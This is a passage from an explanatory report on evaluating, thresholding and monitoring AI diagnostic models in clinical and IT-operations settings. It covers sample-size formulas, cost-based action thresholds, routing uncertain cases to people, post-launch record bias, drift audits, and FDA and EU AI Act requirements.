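Silent running has an advantage over the AMIE study's design, because the model cannot influence the final diagnosis against which it will be scored. The drawback is that the correct diagnosis may never be established in the cases that matter most. If the model flags a possible tumour, but the doctor diagnoses pneumonia and nobody orders a scan, the recorded diagnosis will be pneumonia even if the model was right. The evaluator therefore needs to follow up a sample of disagreements. The plan should also name a clinician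 to review dangerous disagreements at once, so that a possible heart attack, for example, is acted on.

The next step is a **simulation with planted errors**, in which the intended users work through realistic cases with the actual interface and the usual time limits. They should have to gather the facts themselves and be able to order tests. They should know they are evaluating a tool, but not which answers are wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) followed this approach with 46 physicians, who each completed 16 skin cases without being told that some of the model's answers and citations were incorrect.

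The errors should come from the first two stages where possible, because a model's own mistakes may be more or less convincing than invented ones. A comparison group should work on the same cases with the suggestions hidden, as in the Spanish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p and q, each group needs about

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

cases. If 40% of doctors make the model's error without seeing it and 57% make it after seeing it, each group needs about 130 cases in which the model is wrong. The Spanish study had about 50. The number has to be larger still when each doctor contributes several cases, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

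This stage can show whether users reject bad advice and accept good advice. It cannot measure the net effect in practice, because that also depends on how often the model is wrong, and because people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

**Randomised rollout.** If the system passes, the organisation can give it to a random half of its staff. It should usually randomise clinicians or teams instead of patients, because clinicians learn from the tool and would apply what they learned to patients in the comparison group. At Penda, the share of visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger one. Randomising separately within each clinic would prevent the kind of imbalance that complicated the Kenyan trial.

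The size of a trial depends largely on the outcome it measures. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. By the formula above, with their 50% allowance for similarity among each clinician's patients, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. In simulations run after the trial, detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions took more than 100,000. A smaller organisation can measure something more common, such as whether patients with a given set of symptoms received the right test. It should choose a measure that the tool cannot improve just by producing better notes.

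The model and its instructions should stay the same throughout the test. In the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients because responses were too slow, so the overall accuracy is not an exact measure of either model. The organisation should also record whether users opened the advice. Clinicians in the same study reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read the transcript before the appointment. If a tool has no effect, these records help show whether the advice was bad or nobody read it.

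An operations team can randomise by incident. When an alert arrives, software randomly shows or withholds the model's diagnosis from the engineer on call. The team then compares recovery times and the number of actions engineers had to reverse, with and without the diagnosis. Most companies have too few major outages to compare this way, so the trial would rely mainly on smaller incidents, and its result might not hold for a failure that affects many services at once.

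## How to set thresholds for action and monitor results

Even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, the decision to act also depends on how much good the action would do if the diagnosis is right and how much harm if it is wrong. An engineer who is 30% sure of a fault may reasonably move traffic to another data centre, but a surgeon who is 30% sure of a tumour should not remove part of a lung.

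### When confidence is high enough

Let B be the gain from acting on a right diagnosis and H the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting. If the diagnosis has a chance p of being right, acting gains on average

p · B − (1 − p) · H,

which is positive when

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the ratio is 4 to 1 and the threshold is 80%.

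The rule fails if the confidence is inflated. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, those stated at 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time. They pass the 80% threshold, but acting on them gives an average result of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per case, which is a loss. The recalibration described earlier would lower their confidence below the threshold.

Strictly, p should be the chance that the action helps, which can differ from the chance that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a memory leak in last night's software release and 25% to a bad setting in the same release. Neither diagnosis reaches an 80% threshold, but withdrawing the release would fix both problems, so the action has an 85% chance of working.

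People often disagree about H and B, so it helps to check which decisions the disagreement would change. If some doctors think a wrong treatment does twice as much harm as a right one does good, and others think six times as much, their thresholds are 67% and 86%. Both groups would treat at a probability of 95% and not at 50%, so they need to settle the disagreement only for diagnoses between 67% and 86%.

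A threshold also works only if the model's confidence varies from patient to patient. In the 2024 study of 660 hospital patients by Gao and colleagues, the probabilities derived from two older models' next-word predictions always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, although the three diseases being predicted affected 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients. A threshold of 30% would therefore mean treating everybody for all three diseases, and one of 35% would mean treating nobody.

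### When another test is worth it

Often there is a third choice, which is to gather more evidence first. Suppose a test comes back positive with probability s if the diagnosis is right and f if it is wrong, and costs c. Testing, and then acting only on a positive result, gains on average

p · s · B − (1 − p) · f · H − c.

The table uses B = 1, H = 4 and c = 0.1. Like the pneumonia test described earlier, the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 15% of patients without the condition. Doing nothing always scores 0.

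| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Act now | Test, then act if positive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.50 | −0.25 | Do nothing |
| 60% | −1.00 | 0.20 | Test |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 | Test |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.65 | Test |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.77 | Act now |

With the option to test, the single threshold of 80% becomes two. Below 47% the best choice is to do nothing, above 94% it is to act at once, and in between it is to test. The test adds most at 80%, where acting and not acting would be equally good without it. At 30% even a free test would be useless, because a positive result would raise the chance only to 72%, still below the 80% needed to act.

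The option to test also limits the damage from overconfidence. With these numbers, the doctor orders the test when the stated confidence in a diagnosis is 90%. If such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time, the doctor gains 0.35 on average by testing, instead of losing 0.5 by acting without the test. If the stated confidence for the same diagnoses were 95%, the doctor would skip the test and lose 0.5 on average.

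Delay reduces the value of a test because the right action may help less by the time the result arrives. For a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time, testing gains 0.35 if the delay does no harm. If the delay halves the benefit of the right action, the gain falls to about 0.04. If only a quarter of the benefit remains, testing is worse than doing nothing.

The values of s and f must describe what the test adds to the evidence the model already has. If a model based its diagnosis on a chest X-ray, a second program that reads the same X-ray may repeat any mistake the model made, so its agreement should raise confidence much less than agreement from an independent scan would.

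The GSAR cut-offs for outage reports, described earlier, also reflect unequal costs, since Kamelhar says a new investigation typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. But a GSAR score is not a probability, so these formulas cannot be used to calculate its cut-offs.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

If people can quickly undo an action, a mistake does little harm and the threshold is low. Moving traffic to another data centre might do 0.25 units of harm if the diagnosis is wrong, which gives a threshold of 20%. Deleting a database that seems corrupted and restoring an old backup might do 19 units of harm because recent orders would be lost, which gives a threshold of 95%. A team that used one threshold for both actions would wait too long to move traffic or delete the database on too little evidence.

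A reversible action can also serve as a test. If errors stop when engineers roll back a release, the release probably caused them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a rollback usually restarts the service, and the restart alone may have stopped the errors.

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it was wrong. The earlier patient with a fever, a cough and a chest shadow had a tumour with an infection behind it. Antibiotics are easy to stop, but here they might clear the infection and bring down the fever. The doctor would then take the recovery as proof of pneumonia and see no reason to order a scan. The harm from the wrong diagnosis includes months of tumour growth, so H is much larger than the price of a course of antibiotics.

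Restarting a server does no lasting harm to the service, but it wipes the server's memory, which can destroy evidence of what caused the fault. Copying the memory first takes a few minutes and lowers H, because the evidence is still available if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Many organisations plan to let the model handle the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a person. Senoglu and colleagues give the usual argument for this. If clinicians have to verify every answer, the model saves them no time, but if the model flags its doubtful answers, they can concentrate on those.

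Whether referring uncertain cases to a person reduces errors depends on which cases the model and the person each get wrong. Suppose a model makes 185 errors in 1,000 cases and a person working alone makes 120. The model keeps the 700 cases where it is most confident and refers the other 300 to the person. The table compares three invented situations with these totals.

| Situation | Model's errors on the 700 it keeps | Person's errors on the same 700 | Person's errors on the 300 referred | Total errors with routing |
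|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is informative, and the person copes with the referred cases | 35 | 75 | 45 | 80 |
| Confident errors are common | 130 | 84 | 36 | 166 |
| The person finds the same cases hard | 35 | 20 | 100 | 135 |

Routing makes fewer errors than either the model or the person alone only in the top row. When confident errors are common, most of the model's mistakes are never referred to the person. When the person struggles with the same cases as the model, referring those cases prevents few errors, and the model keeps the easy cases that the person would have handled better. In general, routing beats the person alone only if the model makes fewer errors than the person on the cases it keeps.

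Routing may still be worthwhile in the bottom row if nobody has time to read 1,000 cases, but the organisation should recognise that it is accepting 15 extra errors to avoid reading 700 cases. It could also send the hard cases to a specialist or order another test, instead of referring them to someone who finds them equally hard.

The same system can move from one row to another when the cases change. The model that Senoglu and colleagues trained was good at identifying its own errors on familiar image questions. On the hardest questions, every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5 on both of their small models, so referring cases by confidence would have been no better than referring them at random. An evaluator should therefore test on cases like those the system will be used on, and measure the model's and the person's errors separately for confident and doubtful cases.

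### Why records mislead once people act

After launch, checking calibration by comparing the model's confidence with the causes in the organisation's records can be misleading, because the model's advice has influenced those records in at least four ways.

**Treatment changes the outcome.** Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of bacterial infection, and 80 of them are infected. Doctors start antibiotics at once, and cultures taken afterward find bacteria in only 40. The model was calibrated, but the records make it look overconfident by 40 percentage points. A warning that a server will run out of memory also looks false if engineers respond by adding memory.

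**Acting on a diagnosis can destroy the evidence needed to check it.** If a restart brings a service back, engineers may close the incident as "fixed by restart" without finding the cause. Leaving such incidents out of the calculation biases it towards faults that persist after a restart.

**Monitoring can overstate a model's accuracy if doctors test only the diagnoses they accept.** Suppose a model gives 200 diagnoses at 80% confidence and 160 are right. Doctors accept 150 and test them, finding that 135 were right. They reject the other 50 without testing them, though 25 were right. The records then show 90% accuracy, so the model looks underconfident. If a team raised the model's confidence scores to match, it would start acting on weaker diagnoses.

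**The recorded cause may repeat the model's answer.** Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. If people copy 20 of the 30 wrong ones into the records without further tests, the records agree with the model 90 times. The model then looks perfectly calibrated while the team keeps losing 0.5 per case.

These distortions push in different directions, so a team cannot correct for them by assuming that the records always flatter the model.

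### Getting outcomes that can be trusted

The results of silent running provide a baseline free of these effects. After launch, a team can protect its later measurements in several ways.

People can record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, so that any agreement is not the result of copying. This takes time, so a busy clinic might ask for it in a random tenth of cases. Agreement does not establish the true cause, because the person and the model can make the same mistake independently.

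To establish causes, the team needs to audit randomly chosen cases. Reviewers should see the original evidence and any that emerged later, but not the model's answer. The cases should be random because complaints and obvious failures are a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. For example, a patient whose tumour was misdiagnosed as pneumonia may not complain for months.

The audit should include rejected diagnoses. In the example of 200 diagnoses, suppose reviewers follow up a random 20 of the 50 that were rejected and find 10 were right. Each audited case represents 2.5 rejected cases, so about 25 of the 50 were right. Adding the 135 confirmed diagnoses gives 160 out of 200, or 80%, which is the true figure. The same weighting lets a team audit some groups at a higher rate, such as diagnoses that led to action with no human check.

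Sometimes the team can preserve the evidence before anyone acts, for example by taking a blood sample before the first dose. The team can then score the diagnosis on whether the infection or fault was present when it was made, whatever happened afterwards.

### What to log

None of these corrections is possible if the records are incomplete. For each diagnosis, the system should store:

- the exact version of the model, the prompt and any settings or search tools;
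- the evidence the model received or retrieved, as it stood at that moment;
- the diagnosis, the alternatives and the missing evidence the model named;
- the confidence before and after any correction, and the threshold in force;
- the person's own diagnosis, if they recorded one first;
- what the person saw, whether they opened it, what they did and when;
- the final cause, how somebody established it, and whether that person had seen the model's answer.

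Teams are most likely to forget the last item, but without it they cannot separate confirmed causes from copied ones. They need the uncorrected confidence because a new correction has to start from the confidence the model originally stated.

### Detecting drift

Drift, a change in a system's performance after launch, can follow a new model version, an edited prompt or a different mix of cases. The mix can matter a lot even when the model and method stay the same. Senoglu and colleagues tested a method that combines several prompted answers, and on one of their models its ECE was 0.082 for the easiest questions, 0.199 for harder ones and 0.351 for the hardest.

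The earliest warning comes from figures the team can track before outcomes are known, such as the share of diagnoses above the action threshold. Suppose this share jumps from 50% to 65% in a week. Either the cases have become easier or the model has become more confident. The team can find out which by rerunning a fixed set of old cases, since confidence on those will rise only if the system has changed.

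A team should run the old and new versions on the fixed set before changing the model or prompt. It should also rerun the set regularly, in case the provider changes the model without notice. The team still needs to audit recent cases, because the fixed set cannot show how the system performs on new kinds of cases.

Those audits take longer than people expect. The table assumes that diagnoses stated at 90% used to be right 90% of the time. It applies the earlier formula for comparing two rates, with an 80% chance of detecting a change from that rate. The final column uses B = 1 and H = 4.

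| Accuracy after the change | Audited cases needed before and after | Time to collect the later sample at 20 a week | Average gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 each | 34 weeks | 0.25 |
| 80% | about 200 each | 10 weeks | 0.00 |
| 70% | about 60 each | 3 weeks | −0.50 |

At 20 audits a week, a team would probably catch a fall to 70% within a month, but some harm would already have been done. A fall to 80%, which removes all the benefit of acting, could go unnoticed for over two months. A team that cannot wait that long has to audit more cases or temporarily raise the threshold after every change until it has the audit results.

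Checking too often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests a fresh batch of cases each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 weeks if nothing has changed. The team can set a stricter limit for each check, or treat the first alarm as a reason to audit more cases before changing anything.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the main rules for diagnostic software in medicine come from the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, which issued its current guidance on clinical decision support on January 29, 2026. The guidance explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, sets out the four conditions in the law, and a program must meet all of them:

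- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, notes and test results.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely mainly on them.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the program. The output should also show the professional what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, citing automation bias and the fact that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output.

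Under the guidance, which is not binding, a program that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can fall outside device regulation. A program that makes a definitive diagnosis from a scan or advises patients directly is a device.

These recommendations concern what the professional can read. They don't require developers to show that diagnoses given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For the review to catch errors, developers also need the links from claims to evidence described earlier.

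The FDA has not yet settled how to monitor generative AI in use. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. The paper suggests monitoring through periodic benchmarking, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The agency also wants to know how manufacturers can detect updates to another company's underlying model, for instance through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

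The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. The problems with records described above are a good reason for caution, because monitoring can make up for weak evidence before launch only if it measures outcomes that the model has not influenced. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

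The European Union's AI Act goes further on monitoring, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply to AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2028, alongside existing device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The duties for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk start on 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not prescribe a display or a way to test oversight, so a provider would still need to run an experiment with planted errors to find out whether oversight works.

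Several other articles deal with records and monitoring:

- Systems must be able to log events automatically, and the logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out.
- Providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*.
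- Organisations that use a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties appear in the European Commission's *Article 26*, in the wording before the July 2026 amendments.

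Where data-protection law allows, an organisation should keep its logs of diagnoses for as long as it usually takes to discover the true cause. Six months is enough to investigate most outages but may be too short for medicine. If a model mistakes a tumour for pneumonia, the error may surface a year later, and a hospital that has deleted the log by then cannot find out what evidence the model had or what the doctor saw.
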